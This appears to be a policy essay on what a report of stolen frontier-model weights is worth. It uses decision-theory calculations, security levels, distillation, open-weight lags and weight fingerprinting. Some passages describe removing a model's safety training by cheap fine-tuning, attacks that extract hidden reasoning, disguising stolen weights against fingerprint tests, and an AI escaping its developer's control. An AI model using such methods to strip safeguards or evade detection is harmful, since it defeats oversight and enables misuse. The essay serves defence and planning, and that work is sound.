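# What it is worth to know that a rival holds stolen frontier model weights

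## The decision, the people who face it, and what counts as stolen weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train today's most capable models, called frontier models. Many security planners advise these companies to assume that a capable state will steal their weights or already has.

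Suppose an intelligence service reports that a specific rival state holds the weights of a specific model. The developer and its government have already been planning as if this were true, so they may not need to do anything new. They have to decide whether the report should change which software flaws they fix first, how fast they build and release the next model, how they treat the rival, and whom they tell. If it would change none of these choices, the report has little practical value, even if it is accurate.

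### What a copy gives its holder, and what it lacks

In a study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, singled them out because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model: computing power, training data and research. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are a set of files measured in terabytes, and a thief who takes them avoids those costs. By RAND's account, the thief then needs only the model's architecture (the plan of the network) and enough chips to run the model. Running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them anyway.

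Customers of a closed model don't get its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can screen the requests, keep logs and shut accounts. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, says that people who download an open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it or inspect it, and whoever holds a stolen copy of a closed model can do the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, is enough to undo a model's refusals. The head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, said in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He admitted that Llama 2 was not very capable, but a stronger model's refusals also come from its weights, which the holder of a stolen copy can alter. The holder also runs the copy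 on its own machines, so the developer has no logs of its use and no account to shut.

A stolen copy has limits, though, that affect how much alarm a report of theft deserves. It does not come with chips, and *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in December 2026, puts American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. A Chinese agency could run a stolen model, but China as a whole could run far fewer instances of it than the United States could. The copy also falls behind as the developer builds newer versions. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. On that figure, a copy of a model already on sale would put a Chinese holder about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, unless the holder used it to speed up its own research.

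The files also leave out most of what the developer's staff know. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that weights reveal little about how to build a successor beyond the architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief could extract trade secrets by asking it for them. He also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the research secrets too.

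Banerjee's post is a list that he labels as hastily written, but it is useful on motive. He doubts that there is much money in the theft. A state such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices, and another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy but has less reason to if freely available models trail by only a couple of months. He takes two other motives more seriously. A thief may want the model without its safeguards, for mass surveillance or weapons work. Or it may want a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. If that model makes the developer's research five times as fast (his hypothetical figure), it could do something similar for the thief. A thief with either motive has reason to keep the theft secret. A state that published the model or rented it out would face diplomatic consequences, and the developer could recognise its own product.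 Planners therefore have most reason to fear a thief that gives no public sign of having the model, and whose theft a developer would discover only through its own logs or through intelligence work.

### Four events that go by the name of theft

Officials and journalists use "theft" for four different events, but only one of them, copying the weights, gives a rival the model itself.

Most of the accusations of 2026 concern distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The September advisory from the FBI and two other US agencies, covered in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, was about distillation. Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation". A distiller ends up with its own model, which imitates some of the original's abilities. To train it, the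 distiller must send questions through the developer's service in numbers large enough to attract attention. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories held over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A developer can strengthen its safeguards while a rival is distilling its model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of attacks that try to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable training material. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. The developer can't make that kind of update to a copy of the weights on someone else's computers. Distillation does share a danger with theft, because a distilled model can pick up the original's skills without its safeguards.

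Unauthorised access to a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights, because the developer can end the access by closing the account. In April 2026 a group of outsiders reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on security at AI companies, describes this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. Nothing in the essay's description suggests that the group copied the weights.

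Stolen research secrets help a rival build its next model, whereas stolen weights let it use one that already exists. Hunting for the software flaws that a developer's current model can find would therefore be the wrong response to a loss of secrets. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in a case about thousands of pages of confidential AI documents, which prosecutors said he took on behalf of China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters investigation. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of an industry group on protecting AI systems from states, considers research secrets much harder to guard than weights because the part that matters may be a couple of lines of code.

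Even when a rival is after the weights, a report may concern an attempt, possession or use. An attempt can fail, and RAND expects the size of the files to make copying easier to notice and prevent. Possession means that the rival has a complete, working copy. Use means that it is running the copy for an identifiable purpose, such as hacking or AI research. A state might hold a copy for months and do little with it because it lacks chips or fears discovery. A developer can still block an attempt but cannot take back a copy. Until someone learns how the rival is using that copy, defenders have to guess what to protect first.

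### Why planners assume the worst

The assumption of theft grew out of RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each can stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most opportunistic criminals. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercrime and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

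Developers have improved slowly since then. The Palisade talk of February 2024 placed most of them between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3 a year later. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress on another, limiting how much data can leave its network. None of these three informed estimates rests on a published audit, but they are consistent with one another and with the companies' own plans. When AI Lab Watch reviewed those plans, Google DeepMind's recommendations stopped at about SL4, even for models that do AI research with almost no human involvement, and Anthropic's standard aimed to protect against "most attackers".

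A determined state has good odds of stealing weights protected at SL3. The Palisade talk argued that the best state hackers can break into almost any target if they are willing to pay for it, and that most of their break-ins never come to light. It offered some evidence for the second claim: most of the names on leaked lists of the US National Security Agency's targets never appeared in any public disclosure. So the planners' assumption rests on what a state could do if it tried, not on evidence that any state has stolen a particular model's weights.

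Anyone who assumes that a rival state has stolen the weights already has a lot to do. A developer cannot count on refusals or account bans for protection against that state. It should ask what a malicious actor might do with a stolen copy of each internal model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends including this question in every risk assessment. Companies that run important software have to fix the flaws such a model could find, whether or not a rival has it yet. Government planners have to assume that the rival has the abilities of the best American model. Measures like these are theft-robust, meaning that they still work if the weights have been stolen. A report of theft can add value only if it would lead people to do more than this.

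### Who could act on a report

Different organizations hold the knowledge of a theft and the means to act on it. An intelligence agency is likely to learn of the theft first, but the developer has the original model, and neither can repair most of the software a hostile user of the copy might attack.

| Recipient | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The original model, later versions, its own security | Use the original to find out what the copy can do; look for the way in and close it; change release plans |
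| Government | Intelligence, diplomacy, sanctions, military hackers | Check the report; warn others; confront or act against the holder |
| Makers and operators of software | Code and networks that the copy could help attack | Fix flaws, install the fixes, watch for intrusions |

Passing the report along this chain requires arrangements made in advance. In separate work on governing AI security, RAND outlines four models of oversight, one of which combines self-regulation with closer exchange of intelligence between government and industry.

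Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider a theft of model weights from the perspective of the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In their scenario, a US developer has a model that shows strong signs of general intelligence and plans to pause further development until it has adequate safeguards. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The thief may lose control of what it builds, or keep control and use the system for cyber and military attacks.

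The paper offers little guidance on what to do after a theft. It sets out steps for the first 48 hours of a different emergency, in which an AI system slips out of its developer's control, but for theft it has a section on prevention and none on response. The reason it gives is that nobody can "unrelease" weights, which leaves a government few options beyond international coordination with everyone who holds them. The authors also think that a theft is easier to detect once it has happened but that detecting it then is less useful, and they want intelligence agencies to concentrate on catching the intent beforehand. That is sound advice for allocating effort in advance, but it leaves open what to do with a report that arrives too late to prevent the theft. The authors treat the stolen model mainly as a route to more powerful AI, so they have little reason to ask, for instance, whether the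 developer could use its own copy to predict the thief's next targets.

Some of the paper's ten recommendations have advanced since 2024. By May 2026 every major US developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The tests are voluntary, but they should give officials some record of a model's capabilities before anyone steals it. Wasil and colleagues also wanted government auditors stationed inside the companies. At the federal level this is still a proposal. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes it again, using bank and nuclear supervision as models.

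There is little evidence of the drills and response plans they asked for. Inc. Russia, relaying The Washington Post, reports that the Trump administration is modelling AI-related attacks with Cathedral, a young security company. It adds that one of Cathedral's founders, while at the Pentagon, took part in discussions of what would follow if a foreign state gained access to a leading laboratory's research. This detail comes from a single unnamed person close to the company, and it concerns research in general, not weights specifically. None of this is a public plan for responding to a theft of weights.

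### The public record

As of December 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. Weights have leaked in other ways, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

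The break-ins of 2026 reached things other than model weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) recounts how, in July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum into its internal code in under 72 hours, with less than $3,000 worth of AI use. OpenAI told Reuters that this code repository does not contain the weights. In October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Later that month it emerged that the AI startup Cathedral had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. Anthropic says that source code and weights stayed out of reach. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a senior administration official who took the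 episode as a warning that "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind".

The official may be right, but the inference has a gap. Infobae describes each laboratory as if it were two companies, one that guards the model like a vault and one that handles everyday business such as payroll and Slack messages. All of these intruders came in through the second. It is harder to judge how well the first would have kept them out, because the assurances about weights come from the laboratories themselves.

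The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Google's threat analysts list model weights among the high-value targets for espionage. A state that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet, and an agency that discovered the theft might keep quiet too. The lack of a confirmed case also makes it harder to act on a report of theft, because the people responsible have no earlier case to learn from.

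## How to calculate what the intelligence is worth

Even without earlier cases to learn from, planners can estimate what a report of theft is worth by asking how much better they expect to do if they choose a response after reading it rather than before. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information.

Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis, set out the method in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. His example was a company deciding how much to pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid before bidding for a contract. Claude Shannon's earlier theory of communication measured information by probability alone, so an unlikely message carried more information than a likely one. Howard objected that judging how much an uncertainty matters requires knowing the consequences as well as the probabilities.

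Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, apply the same idea to leaks. Some banks ask telephone customers for their mother's maiden name to verify their identity. A customer who mentions her grandmother's maiden name on a blog has probably done herself no harm, but if she mentions her mother's, a criminal could use it to get into her account. Both are ordinary surnames, but they differ in what somebody can do with them. The value of what a government learns about a thief likewise depends on what the government can do with it.

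### The formulas

Suppose planners think the rival has the weights with probability p. Each action *a* that they could take has one cost if they are right and another if they are wrong. Without more information, they should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. With perfect information they would learn the truth first and then choose the cheapest action for that case. What they save is the value of perfect information:

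> minₐ [p × cost(a, theft) + (1 − p) × cost(a, no theft)] − [p × minₐ cost(a, theft) + (1 − p) × minₐ cost(a, no theft)]

The symbol minₐ stands for the lowest figure among the available actions. No report on whether the theft happened can be worth more than the result.

Real intelligence moves the probability without settling it. Planners therefore have to go through everything the agency might tell them, including nothing at all. For each possible report *r* they work out the new probability of theft and the cheapest action at that probability, and then they weight the result by how likely they are to receive that report. The value of imperfect information is:

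> minₐ E[cost(a)] − Σᵣ P(r) × minₐ E[cost(a) | r]

E means expected value, the vertical bar means "given", and Σᵣ means a sum over the possible reports. The sum is calculated before any report arrives, so it gives the value of having the source.

If the same action is best whatever the agency reports, the two halves of the formula are equal and the information is worth nothing, even if it is true and alarming. Its value can't be negative for a single decision-maker, who can ignore it, but information can do harm when rivals react to each other's knowledge. The formula also leaves out the downsides of acting on a report, which may include losing the source.

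### An invented example

The costs in this table are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Only the ratios between them affect the choice.

| Action | Cost if the rival has the weights | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 0 |
| Theft-robust measures | 40 | 10 |
| Strong response | 25 | 60 |

A strong response could be sabotaging the rival's copy, publicly accusing the rival, or rearranging the release schedule around the theft. Such a response works better than theft-robust measures if the theft is real, but it does a lot of damage if it is not.

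If the probability that the rival holds the weights is p, the expected loss is 100p from carrying on, 10 + 30p from theft-robust measures, and 60 − 35p from a strong response. Theft-robust measures have a lower expected loss than carrying on once p passes the first action threshold, 1/7 (about 0.14). The strong response has a lower expected loss than theft-robust measures once p passes the second, 10/13 (about 0.77).

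A quicker way to find a threshold is to take the extra harm an action does if there was no theft, and divide it by the sum of that harm and the extra good the action does if there was one. Theft-robust measures waste 10 if there was no theft and save 60 if there was, which gives 10/70. Moving up to the strong response wastes another 50 or saves another 15, which gives 50/65. Officials who can't agree on a figure for sabotage might still agree that a mistaken strike would do about three times as much harm as a justified one does good. In that case, they should not strike unless they are at least 75% sure there was a theft.

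If planners put the probability of theft at 1, these costs would lead them to choose the strong response. Developers who harden their systems but leave the suspected thief alone are acting as if the probability were between 0.14 and 0.77. That may be sensible, but it is a weaker assumption than the phrase "assume theft" suggests, and it means a report of theft could still change what they do.

With perfect information, planners would incur a cost of 25 if there was a theft and 0 if there was not, so their expected cost would be 25p. Subtracting that from the expected cost of the best uninformed choice gives the following values for perfect information.

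| Probability of theft before the report | Best action without it | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Carry on | 3.75 |
| 0.14 | Carry on or theft-robust measures | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | Theft-robust measures | 12.5 |
| 0.77 | Theft-robust measures or strong response | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | Strong response | 6 |

The intelligence is worth most at the upper threshold, where the two more expensive options look equally good to planners. Above that, its value falls quickly, reaching zero at a probability of 1. At 0.9, planners would respond strongly anyway, so the intelligence helps only in the unlikely case that the rival doesn't have the weights.

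When the probability of theft is 0.5, the intelligence is worth 12.5. Half the time, planners would learn that the theft was real and switch from theft-robust measures to the strong response, which saves 15 and contributes 7.5 to the total. The other half of the time, they would learn that there had been no theft and drop the theft-robust measures, which saves 10 and contributes 5.

Intelligence agencies can rarely provide information worth that 5. One intercepted message might be enough to show that a rival has a model, but to show that it has none, an agency would need to see into every service and laboratory that might be hiding a copy. A state that conceals a theft well looks the same from outside as a state that never committed one. An agency can sometimes disprove a particular claim, for instance by obtaining the supposed copy and finding that it is a different model, but a real copy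 might still exist elsewhere.

If an agency reports no theft, that is still some evidence that none occurred, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many real thefts the agency would catch. Suppose it would catch 60% of them and would mistakenly report a theft in 5% of cases where there was none. If it reports nothing, the probability of a theft falls from 0.5 to about 0.30. That is twice the lower threshold, so the precautions stay in place. The agency would have to catch more than 84% of real thefts before its silence could justify dropping them. The Palisade talk argued that most state break-ins never come to light, and few people who agree would expect an agency to catch that many.

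### What a fallible report is worth

The same agency is more useful when it reports a theft. In 1,000 situations like this one, with a real theft in half of them, the agency would report 300 of the 500 real thefts and raise 25 false alarms in the other 500. Of its 325 reports, 300 would be true, so the probability of a theft after a report (the posterior probability) is 0.92. This is above the 0.77 threshold, so planners should switch to the strong response.

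Each true report then saves them 15 and each false one loses them 50. Over the 1,000 cases they gain 4,500 and lose 1,250, a net gain of 3.25 per case. That is about a quarter of what perfect information would be worth. Most of the shortfall comes from the thefts the agency misses and from its inability to rule a theft out.

If the false-positive rate rises to 20%, the agency still reports 300 real thefts but also raises 100 false alarms, so the posterior probability of theft is 0.75, just short of the threshold. Planners continue with the theft-robust measures they would have used without the report, so it is worth nothing to them. If they launched the strong response anyway, they would lose an average of 0.5 per case. The report is informative, since it raises the probability of theft from one half to three quarters, but in this example it has value only if the false-positive rate is below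 18%. Agencies can be wrong for many reasons, including forgeries and honest confusion with distillation, but only the false-positive rate matters for this calculation.

What planners believed beforehand matters just as much. The next table gives the worth of both sources at other starting points.

| Probability of theft before the report | Worth with 5% false positives | Worth with 20% false positives |
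|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5.55 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At a starting probability of 0.1, either source is useful because a report prompts planners to start on theft-robust measures, and a mistake there loses only 10. At 0.7, the probability is so close to the upper threshold that even the poorer source can raise it above the threshold. At 0.9, neither source has any value, because planners have already chosen the strong response and silence from the better source would lower the probability only to 0.79, which is not low enough for them to drop it.

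### Cheap measures and drastic ones

We can use these figures to test the rule of thumb that intelligence matters least for cheap measures worth taking whether or not the report is true, and most for costly ones that do harm if it is wrong.

Knowing whether a theft happened adds nothing to decisions about cheap measures if planners have already taken them. If theft-robust measures paid for themselves even without a theft, because the same patches keep out criminals, the 10 in the table would become 0, and learning that there had been no theft would save nothing. But a company that has heard the advice to assume theft and hasn't followed it is acting like the planners at 0.1, so a report is worth 3.15 to it purely as a reason to start on the cheap measures.

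The rule is less reliable for drastic measures. A measure that does great harm when the report is wrong can also be a poor choice when the report is right. If the strong response led to a loss of 45 after a real theft instead of 25, theft-robust measures would beat it at every probability, and no intelligence could change the decision. Planners should check that the drastic option would help if they were certain of the theft before they ask how sure they need to be. Some forms of retaliation might fail that test.

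More harm also doesn't mean that a report is worth more. Take the better source again, a starting probability of 0.5 and a strong response that costs 25 after a real theft. Then vary the cost of responding strongly to a theft that never happened:

| Cost of a needless strong response | Worth of the report |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 3.25 |
| 160 | 0.75 |
| 190 or more | 0 |

At 20, planners would respond strongly without any report, so the source helps only when it reports nothing and they can choose a weaker response. At 25 they are undecided, and the report is worth most. Above 25, each false alarm does more harm, until even a report that is 92% likely to be true isn't good enough to act on. Perfect information would be worth 12.5 in every row from 25 upwards. Planners considering a drastic response therefore need better intelligence than this source can offer, and a government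 that wants to keep such options open should spend its money on reducing false alarms.

### Version, date and purpose

Planners who are already sure of the theft gain nothing from having it confirmed, but they may still gain a lot from the details. In another invented case, the strong response comes in two forms, one suited to a rival that uses the copy for hacking and one suited to a rival that uses it for AI research. Each form costs 15 if it fits the rival's purpose and 35 if it does not. If both purposes are equally likely, either form has an expected cost of 25, the same as in the first table. Planners who learn the purpose in advance can choose the form that fits, which lowers the cost to 15. Knowing the purpose is therefore worth 10 to them.

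During the Cold War, Oldham's *A Value for Information* asked readers of a CIA journal whether the United States gained more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of interceptors, and whether it was better to know where the missiles were or how far Soviet fighter planes could fly. He offered a method for answering such questions because the answers affect which collection systems an agency buys and how it uses them. An agency investigating a suspected theft of weights faces a similar choice. Once it is fairly confident that the rival has a copy, another informant who confirms this may be worth less than one who knows which model it is.

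The version matters because models differ a great deal in what they can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on this combined scale, so a rival that stole it would gain far more than one that stole an average model from the same month. The developer also needs to know which version was stolen so it can test which flaws that model can find.

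An analyst who knows the date of the theft can work out how long the rival has had to use the copy and which break-ins since then could involve it. The date also helps the analyst estimate how much longer the copy will give the rival something it would not otherwise have.

### How long the knowledge stays useful

A stolen copy gives a rival an advantage until the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. After that, defenders face the same abilities whether or not the theft took place. The useful life of a report, at least for defence, is therefore:

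> months until the rival would reach that level without the copy − months to detect the theft − months to respond

The best public evidence on how long a rival would take to catch up comes from comparing closed American models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading open-weight developers, such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese. For a state with no strong AI developers of its own, the time lag between closed and open-weight models is the right figure almost by definition, because that state can download whatever the Chinese developers publish.

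The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran both models through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

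AISI describes this gap as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. When a rival steals the weights, defenders lose that time against that rival, and they learn this from a report of the theft.

V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than the range of 4 to 7 months suggests. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few of them, and they lack active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks are at expert level. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrated them slightly. It warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight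 models will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that those jumps have been hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. An October entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Lyptus Research used its own set of 291 tasks and estimated a lag of about 5.7 months for offensive hacking, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

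Estimates of general ability vary more, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures would put it about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which are harder for a developer to train for. On one mathematics contest V4-Pro scored 97% against 100% for GPT-5.5, but on a set of difficult hacking challenges CAISI estimated its score at 32% against 71%. Depending on the tests, the same model is two, five or eight months behind. Planners worried about hacking should use the hacking results and pay little attention to the mathematics.

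The gap also changes over time. On Epoch AI's measure of general ability, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American developers were making distillation harder. The nine-month figure is a journalist's projection, but both pressures are real enough to make a spring estimate outdated by winter.

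ChinaTalk's December 2026 article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* raises a harder problem with these figures. It puts China six to seven months behind, but says the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work through distillation, cheaper second-hand training data and published ideas. The larger figure draws on an estimate from IFP, a US think tank, that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead.

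For a report of theft, the smaller figure is usually the right one, because without the stolen copy the rival would still be distilling American models and learning from them in other ways. The larger figure becomes more relevant if developers manage to block distillers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards seem to have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, a stolen copy would keep a rival ahead of where its own work would have taken it for longer. States would then have more reason to steal weights, and a report that one had done so would stay useful for longer.

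Most of these comparisons count from a model's public release, but American developers often use their best models internally for months before that. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, which is the author's personal estimate. A thief who takes a model before its release gains those extra months too, so the calculation should include them.

The delays are harder to estimate than the gap. There is no record of how long a theft would stay hidden, and only a little evidence on the response delay. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Releasing a fix quickly may therefore expose users for a while, and the response isn't complete until they have installed it.

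The next table assumes a six-month gap for an ordinary model, and invented delays of three months to detect the theft and one month to respond.

| What the rival copied, and when | Months until it would have matched the model | Months left after detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model, on its release day | 6 | 2 |
| An ordinary model, three months after release | 3 | None |
| An ordinary model, two months before release | 8 | 4 |
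| A model seven months ahead of the trend, on its release day | 13 | 9 |

In the last row, a jump like Mythos Preview's counts as seven extra months, which is correct only if the rival's own progress continues on the old trend.

Some knowledge stays useful for longer than this. If the report reveals how the thief got in, it stays useful until the developer closes that route, because a thief could use the same route to steal the next model. And if a rival has used the copy to speed up its own research, it may keep the benefit long after the copy is out of date.

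For everything else, delay means that planners need stronger evidence and gain less from it. In the first example, the strong response saved 15 after a real theft. If this saving builds up evenly over six months and only two are left, it shrinks to 5. A needless response still does an extra 50 of harm, so the threshold rises from 0.77 to 0.91. After the report with 5% false positives, the probability of theft is 0.92, barely above the threshold, and the report is now worth 0.25 instead of 3.25. With one month left, the threshold is 0.95, and the report no longer justifies the strong response.

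## How sure a report of possession can be

An agency that warns a developer "the rival has your model and is using it to find software flaws" is making at least four claims: that data left the developer's network, that the copy was complete, that the rival can run it, and that the rival is using it to find software flaws. To work out how likely they are to all be true, an analyst has to estimate the probability of each claim given the earlier ones, then multiply these probabilities. The probabilities in this table are invented.

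| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Data left the developer's network | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The copy was complete | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The rival can run it | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| The rival uses it for the stated purpose | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The whole story is probably false, even though each step is more likely true than not. An official who hears "probably" four times can easily miss this.

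Few decisions depend on all four claims. A developer that wants to block the route the thief used needs only the first claim, which has a probability of 0.90. A government considering the strong response in the earlier cost example needs to know that the rival has the weights. The probability of that is 0.72, just below the 0.77 threshold. Only a response designed for a rival that uses the copy for hacking depends on all four claims.

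Evidence for a later claim also supports the earlier ones. If an informant watches the rival's staff run the model, the copy must be complete enough to work and the data must have left the developer's systems somehow, even if the developer never finds out how. The table applies only if the thief is the rival the agency names. If the agency doubts that, the table needs a fifth number for it.

### The developer's own logs

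A developer's network logs are the most direct evidence that data left. They may also help with the second claim, because the developer knows how large the complete files are, but a thief can shrink the files before sending them. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the files to a quarter of their size and usually keeps most of the model's ability. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the logs record half a terabyte going to an unknown address. That could be a quarter of the original files, which would be useless, or a compressed copy of the whole model.

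Large data transfers can have innocent causes, such as backups or engineers moving a model between data centres. An intruder may have taken something other than the weights, such as training data, and encryption can prevent the developer from checking. The developer's logs cover only its own network, so it can't tell from them whether the rival can run the copy or what the rival does with it.

### Comparing two sets of weights

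An investigator who has both models can compare their weights directly, looking for an identifying pattern that researchers call a fingerprint. This method works because developers start training from random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain in the finished model.

In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) compared the weights of four small models trained from two random starts on two datasets. Models with the same start had clearly similar weights even when their training data differed, while models with different starts had no significant match even when their data was the same. A rival that distils an American model into one with its own random start should therefore not end up with matching weights, however similar the two models' answers are.

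A thief can try to disguise a copy by reordering the model's weights, flipping their signs or rescaling them, and these changes can leave its answers unchanged if the thief adjusts the rest of the model to fit. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first compares the vocabulary tables of the suspect model and the original, which hold a row of numbers for each token, and uses the tokens that both models share to work out any reordering and sign flips. It then undoes those changes and compares some of the weights in each layer, using a similarity score that rotation and rescaling don't affect.

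In a test on 60 pairs in which one model came from the other and 90 unrelated pairs, the method separated the two groups perfectly. Two older tests, HuRef and REEF, did worse on the same pairs. Given one related and one unrelated pair chosen at random, HuRef would score the related pair higher about 96% of the time, and REEF about 78%. Even with no false alarms in 90 tries, the method's false-positive rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would still be lower than the 5% rate of the source in the earlier example.

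Zhang's test also got a perfect score on a published benchmark, and it is hard to evade. It still found the match after he added random noise as large as the original numbers to two models' vocabulary tables. The noise cut the models' scores on a multiple-choice exam from 50% and 54% to about 26%, close to guessing. In another experiment, he replaced a model's entire vocabulary table and retrained the model. The test found nothing significant after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but after 3.3 billion the calculated odds of a coincidence were one in 10 to the power of 4,750.

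Such a number can mislead officials because it measures only how likely the match is to be a coincidence. It leaves out the chance that somebody gave the analyst the wrong file, or that both developers legally started from the same open-weight model. Developers do build on other companies' models. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a product on a model from China's Moonshot AI, PBS reported. Zhang's test also cannot determine which of two related models came first.

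The good results may also overstate how well fingerprinting would work in a case of espionage. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that researchers have mostly tested fingerprints on fine-tuned models, where detection is considerably easier, and that this may create false confidence. A state that wanted to hide a stolen copy could do more to disguise it than fine-tune it.

A bigger problem for intelligence agencies is that these tests need the suspect model's weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that also needs them and was designed with openly published models in mind. A state that keeps a stolen model secret will not publish it, so an agency would have to obtain the rival's copy some other way. It could then compare the files with the original,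 and would need a fingerprint only if the rival had altered them.

### Marks that the owner plants

A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give odd answers to secret questions. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably came from the developer's model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that an owner needs many of these question-and-answer pairs, partly to lower the rate of false discoveries and partly because some will leak.

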